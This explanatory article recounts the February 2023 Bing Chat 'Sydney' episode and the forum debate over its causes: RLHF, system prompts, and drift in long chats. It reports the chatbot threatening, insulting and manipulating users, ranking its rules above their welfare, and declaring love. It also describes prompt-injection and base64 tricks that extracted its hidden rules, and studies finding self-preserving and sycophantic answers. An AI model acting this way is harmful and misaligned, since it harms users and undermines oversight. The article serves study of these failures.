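# How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum reacted to Bing Chat's "Sydney" in February 2023

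## Bing Chat's launch and the outputs that Hubinger collected

Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing, in limited preview on 7 February 2023. It combined a language model from OpenAI with live web search. Within about a week, users were posting screenshots of replies in which it threatened, insulted or tried to manipulate them. In some of these exchanges it called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for the product, and people soon used that name for the character it took on when it misbehaved.

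The screenshots set off a long argument on LessWrong, a discussion site founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2009, where members had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI ever since. Its smaller sister site, the Alignment Forum, is for researchers working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to have the goals and behavior their developers intend. Only approved members can post on the Alignment Forum, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. The best-known collection of Sydney's outputs, by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, is on LessWrong with its replies.

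### The race to launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In late January, Kahn (2023) described it in *The inside story of ChatGPT* as one of the few products in a generation that bring a technology from engineering departments to the general public. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and saw a chance to challenge Google's dominance of web search. Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. Microsoft presented the new Bing the next day and called the OpenAI model and search system behind it Prometheus.

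Because Microsoft gave people access gradually, some of those who argued about Sydney had never used it. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, said in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* that he had no access and was relying on tweets and articles.

### How a base model becomes a chatbot

A chatbot like this starts as a base model. Developers train a network on a large body of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything before it. The network assigns a probability to every possible token, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since the web contains many lists of them.

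Developers then usually train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues in which an assistant answers a user. This is still next-token prediction, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several of the model's own answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns to turn those preferences into a score, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that score highly. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, RLHF can penalise bad answers that the model tends to give and that nobody thought to cover in the example dialogues.

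The other two ingredients, the system prompt and retrieval, are added only when someone uses the chatbot. The system prompt consists of hidden instructions that the company places before the user's first message. Retrieval adds search results to the model's input before it answers. The model receives all of this as one long text, along with the user's messages and its own earlier replies, and nothing in that text reliably establishes which parts have authority. This is why prompt injection works. A user's message or a web page in the search results can include an order to ignore or reveal the earlier instructions, and the model may comply.

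Many writers on the forums also distinguished between a language model and the character it simulates, which they called a "simulacrum". On this view, a model can write a murderer's lines in a story without wanting anyone dead, and the polite search assistant is a simulated character too. Fine-tuning makes that character much more likely to appear, but others remain possible, and what the model writes next depends on the transcript so far. If a conversation starts to read like a quarrel, a quarrelsome reply becomes more likely.

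### Rules, films, enemies and a declaration of love

In the first leak, the day after the launch, Kevin Liu used prompt injection to get Bing Chat to print its instructions. The programmer Willison (2023) reproduced part of them on 9 February. The rules required Sydney to identify itself as "Bing Search", to keep the name Sydney secret, and to refuse requests for the rules because they were "confidential and permanent". Microsoft's Caitlin Roulston told The Verge that the rules were genuine, and that Sydney was the code name of an earlier chat experience that the company was phasing out. But a Microsoft manager said that the leaked versions left out sample dialogues, and some LessWrong users suspected that the model had made up parts of the longer leaks.

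Marvin von Hagen repeated Liu's trick on 9 February and tweeted the rules. Five days later, according to the encyclopedia article *Sydney (Microsoft)*, he asked Bing Chat what it thought of him. It searched the web, found his tweet, and called him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". It added, "My rules are more important than not harming you." When von Hagen posted the exchange on LessWrong, a moderator at first held it back because it looked a bit like spam, so readers saw Hubinger's post first. One commenter dismissed the exchange as a token predictor matching von Hagen's input to science-fiction stories about man against machine. Another replied that stories have driven people to real violence.

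The next user, who had done nothing of the kind, asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing nearby. The film had been in cinemas since December, but Bing Chat insisted that the year was 2022 and that the film had not come out yet. It suggested that the user's phone might have a virus and told them, "You have not been a good user."

One user pointed out that Bing Chat was vulnerable to prompt injection, and the chatbot began calling them its enemy. Another user removed every mention of Bing from one of these hostile exchanges before using Bing to translate it. By that user's account, the chatbot still recognized where the text had come from and became hostile toward them.

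The conversation that reached the most people was with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* technology columnist. On the evening of 14 February, he talked to the chatbot for more than two hours about its rules, its feelings towards its creators and its secret wish to be human. He also brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that stays hidden. Hot Air's *Bing's chatbot is really scary* (2023) quotes the transcript, in which the chatbot wrote that it was tired of being limited by its rules. According to Roose, the chatbot then declared its love for him "out of nowhere", would not drop the subject, and argued with him when he said that he loved his wife.

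Roose had clearly invited the talk of hidden desires, but it is harder to say that he invited the declaration of love, because he tried to change the subject.

### Hubinger's post

On 15 February, Hubinger (2023) collected a set of these outputs in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, and he kept adding to it. He found them "definitely worse" than the ChatGPT jailbreaks he had seen (prompts written to get round a chatbot's training). He was mainly surprised by how bad the fine-tuning seemed. Both products used OpenAI's technology, and ChatGPT had been public for two and a half months, yet many of Bing Chat's failures looked new or more severe. His one tentative explanation, which he found scary, was that a larger underlying model might be harder to correct.

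Hubinger admitted that he could not be certain every screenshot was real. He included only examples that came with screenshots, and he thought they had too much in common for different people to have forged them independently. The same kinds of failure recurred, as did signs of machine-written text, such as heavy repetition, that a human would find hard to fake.

This was a reasonable argument, and other evidence soon supported it. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, failed to reproduce the stories by typing in the same prompts, but succeeded when he followed up on von Hagen's tweet. Roose published his transcript, and Microsoft employees also discussed the behaviour as real. However, a screenshot cannot show everything the user typed before it, which matters a good deal when judging whether the user provoked the behaviour.

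A commenter on Hubinger's post complained that threats and hostility were wildly overrepresented in the list, and guessed that most of what Bing Chat did against Microsoft's wishes was making up sources. One reply was that threatening customers is surely the worst thing a company's chatbot can do to them, and that nobody was surprised by the made-up sources because ChatGPT produced them too. Both points seem right. Hubinger's list is good evidence that Bing Chat could behave in ways that ChatGPT rarely did, but it doesn't show how often Bing Chat did so.

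That limit also affected the wider debate, because many people were reasoning from the same dozen or so conversations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised Hubinger's list in *AI #1* and reprinted a shortened version, and Karnofsky referred his readers to Mowshowitz for examples.

### Trouble before the launch

Willison (2024), in *Notes from Bing Chat*, wrote that the product "instantly started misbehaving" when Microsoft launched it. Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, posted user logs on LessWrong that showed the chatbot already misbehaving in November 2022, about three months before the preview. The press had not yet written about Sydney, so the chatbot could not have found such coverage through web search.

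Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, gave a different account on Twitter. He called the hostility "a genuine surprise", because Sydney had been running in several markets for a year, mostly India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He said Microsoft had concentrated on accuracy, security and the usual issues of responsible AI. Pope's logs are hard to reconcile with his account. The year without such complaints is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because by Parakhin's own account the first version ran on an older model, Turing-Megatron, and Microsoft moved to OpenAI's technology later. Feedback from before the switch therefore didn't cover the new model.

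OpenAI seems to have been less surprised. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing to integrate its technology without training it more.

According to later accounts, Microsoft had tested GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind Bing Chat, on the public in India. A *Journal* investigation, summarised by Windows Central, described the test as a breach because a joint safety board had not approved it first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly attended a meeting where he could have disclosed this but did not, though Windows Central noted that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz revisited the episode in the *New Yorker*, drawing on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report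 claims*, they dated the test to 2022 and reported that OpenAI had advised against it.

In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team until 2024, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). She did not think the model itself posed a huge risk. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she was concerned about the precedent, because a company that expects its systems to become more powerful needs safety processes that people reliably follow. The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026),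 but the case was about how OpenAI had changed since its founding, so the verdict does not settle what happened in India.

OpenAI's board appears to have known little about any of this. Helen Toner, a former board member, said in a 2024 podcast that the company had launched ChatGPT without telling the board in advance. Fortune (2024) reported that she also said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

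All of this reflects very badly on the process, but it is much weaker evidence of Sydney's hostility, since the complaint about India was that nobody had reviewed the model. Pope's logs better support the claim that the hostility predated the launch.

### Were users provoking it?

In a comment on Hubinger's post, lc called most such chatbot failures "extraordinarily cheesy", because they involve a person working hard to coax the AI into acting misaligned. lc argued that people who complain about these failures are asking for a resistance to misuse that we don't expect from any other tool, or even from other people. But lc found Bing Chat a little more concerning because it seemed to be misbehaving by accident.

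The pseudonymous janus, whose essay *Simulators* had done much to popularise talk of simulated characters, replied that the hostility often appeared when users were not trying to elicit anything. Many of the people in the screenshots were provoking the chatbot, for instance by questioning its behaviour, calling it "kiddo" or having it look up somebody who had written about prompt injection. But its reactions were distinctively defensive and easily wounded, and this was consistent across users. janus concluded that the reactions came mostly from the model, and perhaps partly from the system prompt, and that users were triggering something already there.

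janus also offered a comparison that others could check. None of these prompts would produce anything similar in ChatGPT or in Claude, the chatbot from the AI company Anthropic. To get malice out of those, a user basically had to ask for an evil character, and often had to trick the system into playing one. lc did not disagree. The person who had said "kiddo" then turned up to explain that they had meant it kindly, and that the chatbot "still got cranky".

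janus had the better of this exchange, though the incidents do not all support the point equally. Roose spent two hours asking a chatbot about its dark side, and his transcript alone would not prove much. The *Avatar* case is far stronger, since the user wanted cinema times and, at most, stuck to the correct date. A user can set off a reaction like that without having written it, and ChatGPT's users were contradicting their chatbot every day without being told that they were bad users.

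## How training might explain why Sydney differed from ChatGPT

Hubinger's "scary hypothesis" was that Microsoft had built Bing Chat on a larger or more capable model than ChatGPT's, and that agentic failures are harder to remove from such models. In an agentic failure, the chatbot acts as though it were pursuing a goal, for instance by threatening a user to protect its rules. If he was right, the usual training would become less effective as companies built bigger models.

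### Do larger models behave worse?

His evidence came from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (December 2022), which he had written with Ethan Perez and many others, mostly at Anthropic. They had language models write 154 sets of test questions, then used them to test models with different amounts of RLHF and different sizes, up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models more often chose answers that favoured acquiring resources or keeping their current goals. They also more often repeated a user's opinions back to them, a tendency known as sycophancy. More RLHF made some such tendencies worse, including stating a wish to avoid shutdown.

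Before any RLHF, the effects were fairly modest. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern estimated from the paper's charts that the two largest base models gave self-preserving answers about 60% of the time, while smaller models stayed near the 50% expected from random guessing. The largest base model gave sycophantic answers about 75% of the time, where guessing would again give 50%. The models were also answering a questionnaire, which is different from threatening a real person.

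Gwern had used the same paper to explain why Sydney reacted so viciously to hackers, and two people objected. Evan R. Murphy pointed out that the models in the paper were simulating an "Assistant" character, and that careful prompting or fine-tuning might get the abilities of a large model without that character. But he conceded that Sydney probably was such a character, and Gwern replied that this was all his explanation needed.

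The other objection, from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, is harder to answer. If large models are sycophantic with or without RLHF, why did Sydney argue with its users so much? Gwern replied that Sydney was polite enough until someone started an argument or it retrieved something, and that 75% is hardly a guarantee. But nostalgebraist had tried to reproduce the result on OpenAI's models, and found sycophancy in some of the fine-tuned models and none of the base models. So the paper's finding may not apply to OpenAI's models. If it doesn't, Sydney's lack of flattery suggests that it was still close to a base model, which is a different explanation from Hubinger's.

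### Hubinger's other hypotheses

Hubinger did not insist on the scary version. A commenter offered a "dismissive" one, that the developers had used RLHF to give the chatbot a different character and had chosen its personality badly. Hubinger agreed that there were many plausible explanations, and that it was difficult to choose without knowing more about the training. He added several of his own:

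- The developers had done little or no RLHF, so the model was mostly predicting what something called Bing Chat would say.
- They had done RLHF differently, with other instructions or very different raters.
- RLHF depends heavily on what happens early in training, and by chance this run had settled on a different character.
- The model had a different structure. It might, for example, be a small model that OpenAI or Microsoft had trained to copy a larger one (a "distilled" model), which is cheaper to run.
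- The model was over-optimised. The score used in RLHF is only an estimate of what people like, and a model that trains against it for too long can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Hubinger thought Sydney's personality resembled other over-optimised models he had seen.

The first and last of these are close to opposites, since one attributes Sydney's behavior to too little RLHF and the other to too much. Another commenter wondered whether someone had trained the model to use emojis all the time, and it had picked up the manner of the typical person who does that.

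### Gwern's argument

On 17 February, two days after the post, Gwern left a long comment with a much more specific story.

Gwern thought that OpenAI and Microsoft, though allies, shared as little as they could. Microsoft appeared to run OpenAI's technology on its own systems, so it must have received something, and he guessed it was just a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's parameters. OpenAI would have kept its "crown jewels": the user feedback, the paid contractors' data and the working RLHF code behind ChatGPT.

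Bing Chat probably didn't use ChatGPT's checkpoint, either. Microsoft had said its model was more powerful, and Satya Nadella, its chief executive, would only call it "the next-generation model", as *Sydney (Microsoft)* records. Bing Chat also replied faster than ChatGPT, which fitted rumours that GPT-4 used only part of its network for each token. Gwern thought some version of GPT-4 was the most likely candidate.

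Gwern also thought Microsoft had too little time to build its own RLHF system, collect the ratings and fit the result into a search engine. ChatGPT had been out for about two and a half months, and nobody had expected it to be such a hit. Supervised fine-tuning is far easier, because it needs only working training code and a file of good dialogues, so an engineer under pressure to deliver in two months would choose it.

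Bing Chat's outputs also suggested that it hadn't been through RLHF. Base models tend to get stuck in loops, and RLHF trains this out because human raters hate it. Bing Chat looped a great deal. In the *Avatar* conversation, it produced a run of sentences beginning "I have" and "You have not". It would also try poems that didn't rhyme, which ChatGPT generally refused to do. Executives had blamed the persistence of the name Sydney on vaguely described "pretraining" during hasty development. Microsoft could have deleted the name in seconds if it had appeared only in the system prompt, so Gwern suspected that it appeared throughout the fine-tuning data.

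Gwern concluded that Sydney was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, possibly including old chatbot data. Microsoft had plenty of that data because its chatbot Xiaoice had been popular with young people in China for years. Training on it might account for Sydney's emojis and what Gwern called "teen-girl-like manipulation".

This would explain how Sydney could become hostile without anyone having trained it to. The model would play the polite assistant while the user's messages resembled the example dialogues, but it could still slip into one of the base model's nastier characters when they didn't. Without RLHF, no raters would have given those characters' replies low scores during training.

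It is a good argument, but the schedule only matters if OpenAI, which already had a working RLHF system, refused to use it on Microsoft's behalf. Microsoft also had longer than two and a half months. Jordi Ribas, who led search and AI there, said that OpenAI had demonstrated the new model in the summer of 2022, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model*. Gwern allowed for this in a footnote, where he raised his estimate to about six months and noted that OpenAI and DeepMind had been working on the method for more than six years. That reply is fair if Microsoft was starting from nothing, without OpenAI's help, and weak otherwise.

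### What Bird and Parakhin said about the training

Gwern then found a description of the system in Microsoft's launch presentation, given by Sarah Bird, who led the company's responsible-AI engineering for new models. Her team had the OpenAI model pretend to be a hostile user and hold thousands of conversations with Bing. They also rewrote the guidelines that expert linguists use for labelling text as instructions for the model, and revised them until its labels largely matched the experts'. The model could then label the conversations by itself, which let the team see where Bing was failing and test fixes. Her example of a harm was a user who wants help planning an attack on a school.

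Gwern was struck that Bird never mentioned RLHF. He also called the thousands of harmful conversations a "huge red flag", because breaking ChatGPT took human ingenuity and a machine was apparently breaking Bing in bulk. But he misread Bird, who described thousands of "potentially harmful" conversations used as test cases and didn't say how many Bing failed. Her not mentioning RLHF is only slightly better evidence. She did say that Microsoft was working with OpenAI to improve the model "through fine-tuning", and many people in the field, including at OpenAI, use that word for both RLHF and supervised training. Gwern thought that someone from Microsoft probably meant only supervised training.

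Her account is more useful for showing what Microsoft was looking for. In 2016 the company's chatbot Tay soon began posting racist and sexist messages, and Fortune (2023) reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called this a catalysing event. A company with that history would naturally test for slurs and violence, but sulking, or telling a married man that he doesn't love his wife, is much harder to put on a checklist. Parakhin later tweeted that the simulated attacker was less creative than real users and "very nice by default", so it may never have started the kind of quarrel that triggered Sydney's behaviour.

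In other tweets, Parakhin said that Bing Chat ran on "the best model OpenAI has produced to date", with "quite a bit" of modification. For example, it had to understand the internal syntax of Bing's search and hand work to a cheaper model where possible. On 1 March 2023, someone asked how Bing Chat's new modes differed, and he listed "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" along with different prompts.

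Gwern thought this tweet suggested that Microsoft had only just started using RLHF, because otherwise there would be no reason to mention it as a big change. But the phrase can be read at least as naturally as describing several models that had each had both kinds of training, in different ways. The tweet shows that RLHF was in use by 1 March, but not whether it was used to train the early February model.

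Gwern also raised the possibility that Microsoft received a model that had already been through RLHF and then fine-tuned it on dialogues, which might have mostly undone the RLHF. This would fit many of the same facts, but he didn't know of anyone who had tried something so strange, since RLHF usually comes last.

### Rival explanations

Jacob Pfau suggested that training against manipulation had generalised badly. A model that learns to stand firm against people trying to trick it might come to treat an ordinary complaint as a trick. This explanation fits Sydney's defensiveness towards von Hagen very well and the *Avatar* case fairly well, but there is no direct evidence of any such training. When a commenter stated as fact that Microsoft had deliberately made Sydney a bit aggressive towards prompt injectors, Gwern asked how anyone could know that.

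The system prompt, which Microsoft called a "metaprompt", could have had a similar effect without any training. One commenter thought it clearly explained some of the odd phrases. For example, Bing Chat would describe its instructions as "confidential and permanent" even when nobody had asked whether they were permanent. The repetitive format of the rules might also have encouraged repetitive replies, and the instructions to resist manipulation might have encouraged aggression.

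The strength of this argument depends on whether the leaked prompt was real, which Gwern and janus disagreed about. Gwern at first called the long leaks fake, because they mentioned commands that Sydney could not have had and lacked the sample dialogues. janus did "not buy this for a second", having extracted the same text many times without a web search. The text had also changed when Microsoft updated Bing, which memorised training data would not do. janus then found a sample dialogue too, with a speaker labelled "Human A", and got a verbatim copy by having the chatbot write it in base64, which encodes text as letters and digits.

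Gwern retreated to saying that the leaks were neither completely fake nor completely real, and so were useless to him, because a model that can invent a plausible prompt can't confirm anything you didn't already know. janus replied that you can ask in several different ways and see which parts stay the same. janus was right about the main point, and Microsoft had confirmed that the shorter set of rules was genuine. But an instruction to keep a secret doesn't tell a chatbot to threaten people, and many chatbots have had one without behaving like this. The prompt probably helped determine which topics triggered Sydney's outbursts, but it does much less to explain why the outbursts happened.

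Later evidence gives some support to the commenter who blamed a badly chosen personality. In 2026 Parakhin, by then at Shopify, talked about Sydney in *Shopify’s AI Phase Transition*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. According to the show notes, which MarketNews reposted, the episode covers why Sydney's "personality was not an accident". The notes also mention "deliberately shaping AI character". So Microsoft apparently wanted a chatbot with some character. It probably didn't want one that threatened its customers, and Parakhin had called the hostility a surprise at the time. Winaero reported that the earliest versions of Sydney had a different personality, and that everything changed when OpenAI provided the new model in summer 2022. If that is right, the new model made a difference too, and Microsoft's intentions and its old chatbot data can't fully explain Sydney's behavior.

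Some of the counter-evidence suggested that the model wasn't GPT-4. Its knowledge seemed to stop in 2021, which looked old for a new model. Gwern answered that Microsoft had seen the model by the summer of 2022, so OpenAI must have collected the data well before that. He was right, as GPT-4's training data turned out to end mostly in September 2021.

Bing Chat's logic and mathematics were also weaker than people expected of GPT-4. As evidence of stronger ability, Gwern pointed to a riddle in base64 that it had solved. The riddle asked for three celebrities whose first names begin with the *x*th letter of the alphabet, where *x* = ⌊√7⌋ + 1. The square root of 7 is about 2.6, which rounds down to 2, so *x* is 3 and the letter is C. Search would hardly help. Another user found that ChatGPT could also solve the riddle, but not reliably. In one attempt, ChatGPT decoded "celebrities" as "celeries"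 and offered Celery, Carl and Cathy.

### What Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and Microsoft announced that the new Bing had been running on an early version of it. Gwern had guessed this, but he had also had doubts. An anonymous source had told him that the model wasn't GPT-4, and for a while he thought it might be a GPT-3 with a lot of extra training.

He then added a note to his comment saying it was now confirmed that Sydney was "a non-RLHFed GPT-4". Microsoft's announcement confirmed that Sydney was GPT-4 but did not mention RLHF.

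Gwern's other evidence was OpenAI's warning to Microsoft, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2023. According to the paper's unnamed sources, the warning concerned a chatbot based on an unreleased GPT-4 "that hadn't been given more training", and OpenAI said that reducing "inaccurate or bizarre responses" would take time. Roach, a reporter at Digital Trends, thought that events had proved the warnings right, and they clearly had. Gwern went further and called the report proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. But "more training" could mean a first round of RLHF, a longer one, or better supervised training, so OpenAI could have given the same warning about a model that had been through some RLHF but needed much more.

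OpenAI's report on GPT-4 doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't identify the version that Microsoft used. OpenAI says it finished the main training in August 2022, then spent about six months making the model safer and better behaved, partly through RLHF. The report compares the released model with an earlier one, "GPT-4-early", which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions but not yet trained to be helpful and harmless. So there were stages between the raw base model and the finished product, and Bing Chat could have come from any of them.

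Little or no RLHF, the first hypothesis on Hubinger's list, is therefore the best explanation of the difference, though the claim that Sydney had none at all remains Gwern's inference. This counts against the scary hypothesis. Bing Chat did use a more capable model, as Hubinger suspected, but OpenAI put the finished GPT-4 into ChatGPT that March and no second Sydney appeared. More training seems to have been enough to deal with failures this visible. In February, one commenter had already concluded that if Gwern was right, Sydney was not evidence that OpenAI's kind of RLHF fails on larger models. This did not reassure Gwern, because the many hacks of ChatGPT had exposed problems with RLHF. He compared the people patching them one at a time to programmers who have spent decades fixing individual memory bugs without giving up the languages that allow them.

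### Did Sydney show that RLHF made chatbots viable?

Gwern's theory also became part of an older argument about whether safety researchers had sped up AI by inventing RLHF. Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, from January 2023, defends his work on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. It argues that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation learning (training on good examples) worked nearly as well.

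Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled by this so soon after ChatGPT. He said RLHF was roughly the only thing separating ChatGPT from GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that people could compare two of OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on human-written examples and on model outputs that raters had given full marks, while it had trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF. The difference was real but modest. He thought ChatGPT had taken off because it was a chatbot that anyone could easily use, and that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

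To Habryka, Sydney looked like the missing test of alternatives to RLHF. If Gwern was right, Microsoft had spent a few months on the next best method, and the result was "economically unviable". Gwern agreed that scores on tame test questions are a poor guide to how a product will fare once the public starts attacking it. He also warned that Christiano's comparison had left out live search, whose effects were hard to predict.

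Another commenter accepted Gwern's account but concluded that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, with results much worse than supervised training on highly rated data can achieve. The commenter cited Sydney's repetition as evidence, since text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA didn't have this problem even though neither had been through RLHF. Habryka found this plausible but was sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, its failures would still be substantially worse than ChatGPT's.

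The commenter's point is strong, and it also weakens Gwern's original argument, because repetition turns out to be a sign of poor fine-tuning in general, not of missing RLHF in particular. Bing Chat differed from ChatGPT in its base model, data, prompt and access to search, so it was not a clean test of one training method. Habryka could still argue that a rich company in a hurry had apparently tried to do without much RLHF and had embarrassed itself, which is some evidence of what companies would have done in practice. His bet could not settle this, because Microsoft never met the bet's condition. By 1 March, Parakhin was already talking about RLHFed models.

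## Long conversations, live search and Microsoft's turn limits

Little or no RLHF may explain why Bing Chat could turn hostile, but not why it did so only in some conversations. Microsoft and the forums repeatedly raised two possible triggers, conversation length and live web search.

### Losing track of who said what

Microsoft gave its first official explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, a mostly cheerful review of the preview's first week that appeared on 15 February, the day of Hubinger's post. Microsoft reported that 71% of users had given the AI's answers a thumbs up. But in chats of 15 or more questions, it said, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit its "designed tone". According to Microsoft, a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the person it was talking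 to. The company thought this took a lot of prompting, so most people would never see it.

Parakhin was more specific on Twitter, where he blamed a "tagging issue". Tags in the transcript mark the speaker of each message, but in long chats the model mixed up the speakers and just continued the pattern, so an argument would most likely lead to more arguing. Users could cause this by writing rude or strange things for several turns, until the model began predicting the user's next message instead of replying to the last one. Starting a new chat would fix it.

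This explanation is plausible for quarrels in which the user was rude first, but it fits Roose's conversation less well. He was trying to change the subject while the chatbot declared its love, so it was hardly copying his tone. The explanation also doesn't fit von Hagen's case, where the hostility followed a web search about him, with no sign of a long quarrel beforehand.

### Errors that compound

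Gwern thought long chats went wrong because of how the model was trained. A model that learns by imitation is trained only on good conversations, so it never learns how to recover from a bad one. Once it makes a mistake, that mistake becomes part of the input for its next reply. The input is then less like the training examples, which makes another mistake more likely.

There is a standard bound for this problem in the theory of imitation learning. Suppose that in familiar situations the model makes a mistake on a fraction ε of its turns, and that each bad turn costs 1. If it always recovered at once, the expected cost over a conversation of T turns would be εT. In the worst case it never recovers, and one mistake can spoil up to T turns. The expected extra cost is then at most

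εT × T = εT².

With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.25 bad turns for a 5-turn chat and 25 for a 50-turn chat, a hundredfold increase for a chat ten times as long. If the chatbot recovered immediately after each error, the figures would be only 0.05 and 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody outside Microsoft knew Sydney's error rate. The formula also gives only an upper bound, so a real chatbot could do much better.

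Gwern called this the "DAgger problem", after an algorithm that addresses it by collecting an expert's corrections in situations the learner's own actions have led to. RLHF has a similar advantage because it works on the model's own replies. Gwern thought this was why ChatGPT tended to "snap out of it" after a strange reply, while Sydney got wilder. He did not think Microsoft could get the same result by labelling bad conversations. Labelling a dialogue as inappropriate romance may help a filter catch the next one, but it doesn't teach the chatbot how to return to a professional tone.

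The two explanations are compatible, since both have the model continuing a conversation that has already gone wrong. If Parakhin was right, better tags would fix much of the problem, but on Gwern's account a perfectly tagged conversation could still go wrong. Gwern's account fits Roose's conversation better. Neither explains hostility in the first few turns.

### The Waluigi effect

In March 2023 *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* appeared on LessWrong with a more ambitious theory, named after the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. Its main claim is that training a model to have some trait makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. The author gives three reasons:

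- Rules tend to appear in texts where people break them. A forum that bans talk of pink elephants has probably had some.
- Describing a character in detail is hard, but once you have done it, the opposite character takes only a few changes of sign.
- Stories usually pair a hero with a villain.

The author then conjectures that once the model falls into the bad character, it seldom leaves. A polite chatbot might be sincere or only pretending. A rude reply rules out the sincere character, but a polite reply doesn't rule out the pretender, because pretenders are polite too. The model is therefore more likely to turn rude as the chat gets longer. The author's evidence was Hubinger's list, in which Bing Chat turned rude and never became polite again. As *thoughts on the waluigi effect* (2023) notes, you can accept either this "collapse conjecture" or the effect itself without the other.

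The first objection in the comments was that polite replies count as evidence against the pretender, even though they can't rule it out. In one commenter's example, the sincere character always outputs A, the pretender outputs A or B with equal chance, and the two start out equally likely. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the sincere character. As the conversation gets longer, the chance of having seen a B approaches 50%, not 100%.

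Another commenter defended the conjecture by pointing out that a language model can only read a limited amount of text. If it can read only the last ten outputs, even ten As in a row leave the pretender with a probability of 1 in 1,025. If the pretender also keeps producing B after its first B, a permanent flip eventually becomes certain. The author accepted the point about limited memory but conceded that flips "aren't inevitable", since a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

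The limited-memory argument works mathematically, but it doesn't help much with Sydney. In the example, after ten As the chance of a B at each further step is only about 1 in 2,000, so the flip, though certain, may take thousands of steps. Bing Chat flipped within a single conversation. One commenter noticed that flips seemed to come sooner than limited memory would predict. Another, who had never seen a flip, suspected that people were picking the quick examples.

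Hubinger's list is weak evidence here as well, because he was collecting bad behaviour and users who receive a threat often take a screenshot and stop. Conversations in which Bing Chat calmed down again were much less likely to make the list. The post also concludes that RLHF is "irreparably inadequate". A commenter found this extreme, and a chatbot with little or no RLHF is poor evidence for that conclusion.

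### How later models drift

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for changes of character inside three openly available models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play up to 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and recorded its internal activity. They then took the difference between the average activity across these roles and the activity when the model answered as its usual self. This gave them a scale, with the ordinary assistant at one end, on which they could place any reply.

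Other AI models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. Typical triggers were messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings or describe its experiences, which is close to what Roose was doing. So length alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause the drift, and the subject matters a great deal.

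The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written and less on where the model already was. This result, the most directly relevant to Gwern's explanation, fits poorly with the idea that errors accumulate by themselves, though the user's message is itself partly a response to the conversation so far. It also suggests that an ordinary request can often bring a model back, which counts against the collapse conjecture.

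However, developers had trained all three models well beyond imitation, so these are the kind of chatbots that Gwern expected to recover. The experiment shows that some drift remains after fuller training, but it doesn't show what a model like Sydney would do. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, a model moved steadily away from the assistant end and finally encouraged suicidal thoughts.

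At the far end of the scale, where the Waluigi theory would predict the assistant's evil twin, the researchers found bards, ghosts and mystics. Models that they pushed hard in that direction often became theatrical and poetic. Some of these characters are harmless, but the further a model's first reply was from the assistant end, the more often it answered a harmful question in the next turn, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. By stopping two of the models from moving too far along the scale, the researchers cut harmful replies to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without hurting performance on four standard tests.

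### The turn limits

Microsoft had no such tool in February 2023 and resorted to a blunt limit on conversation length. On Friday 17 February, in a second post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, it announced a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. Microsoft said the vast majority of people found their answers within 5 turns, and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages.

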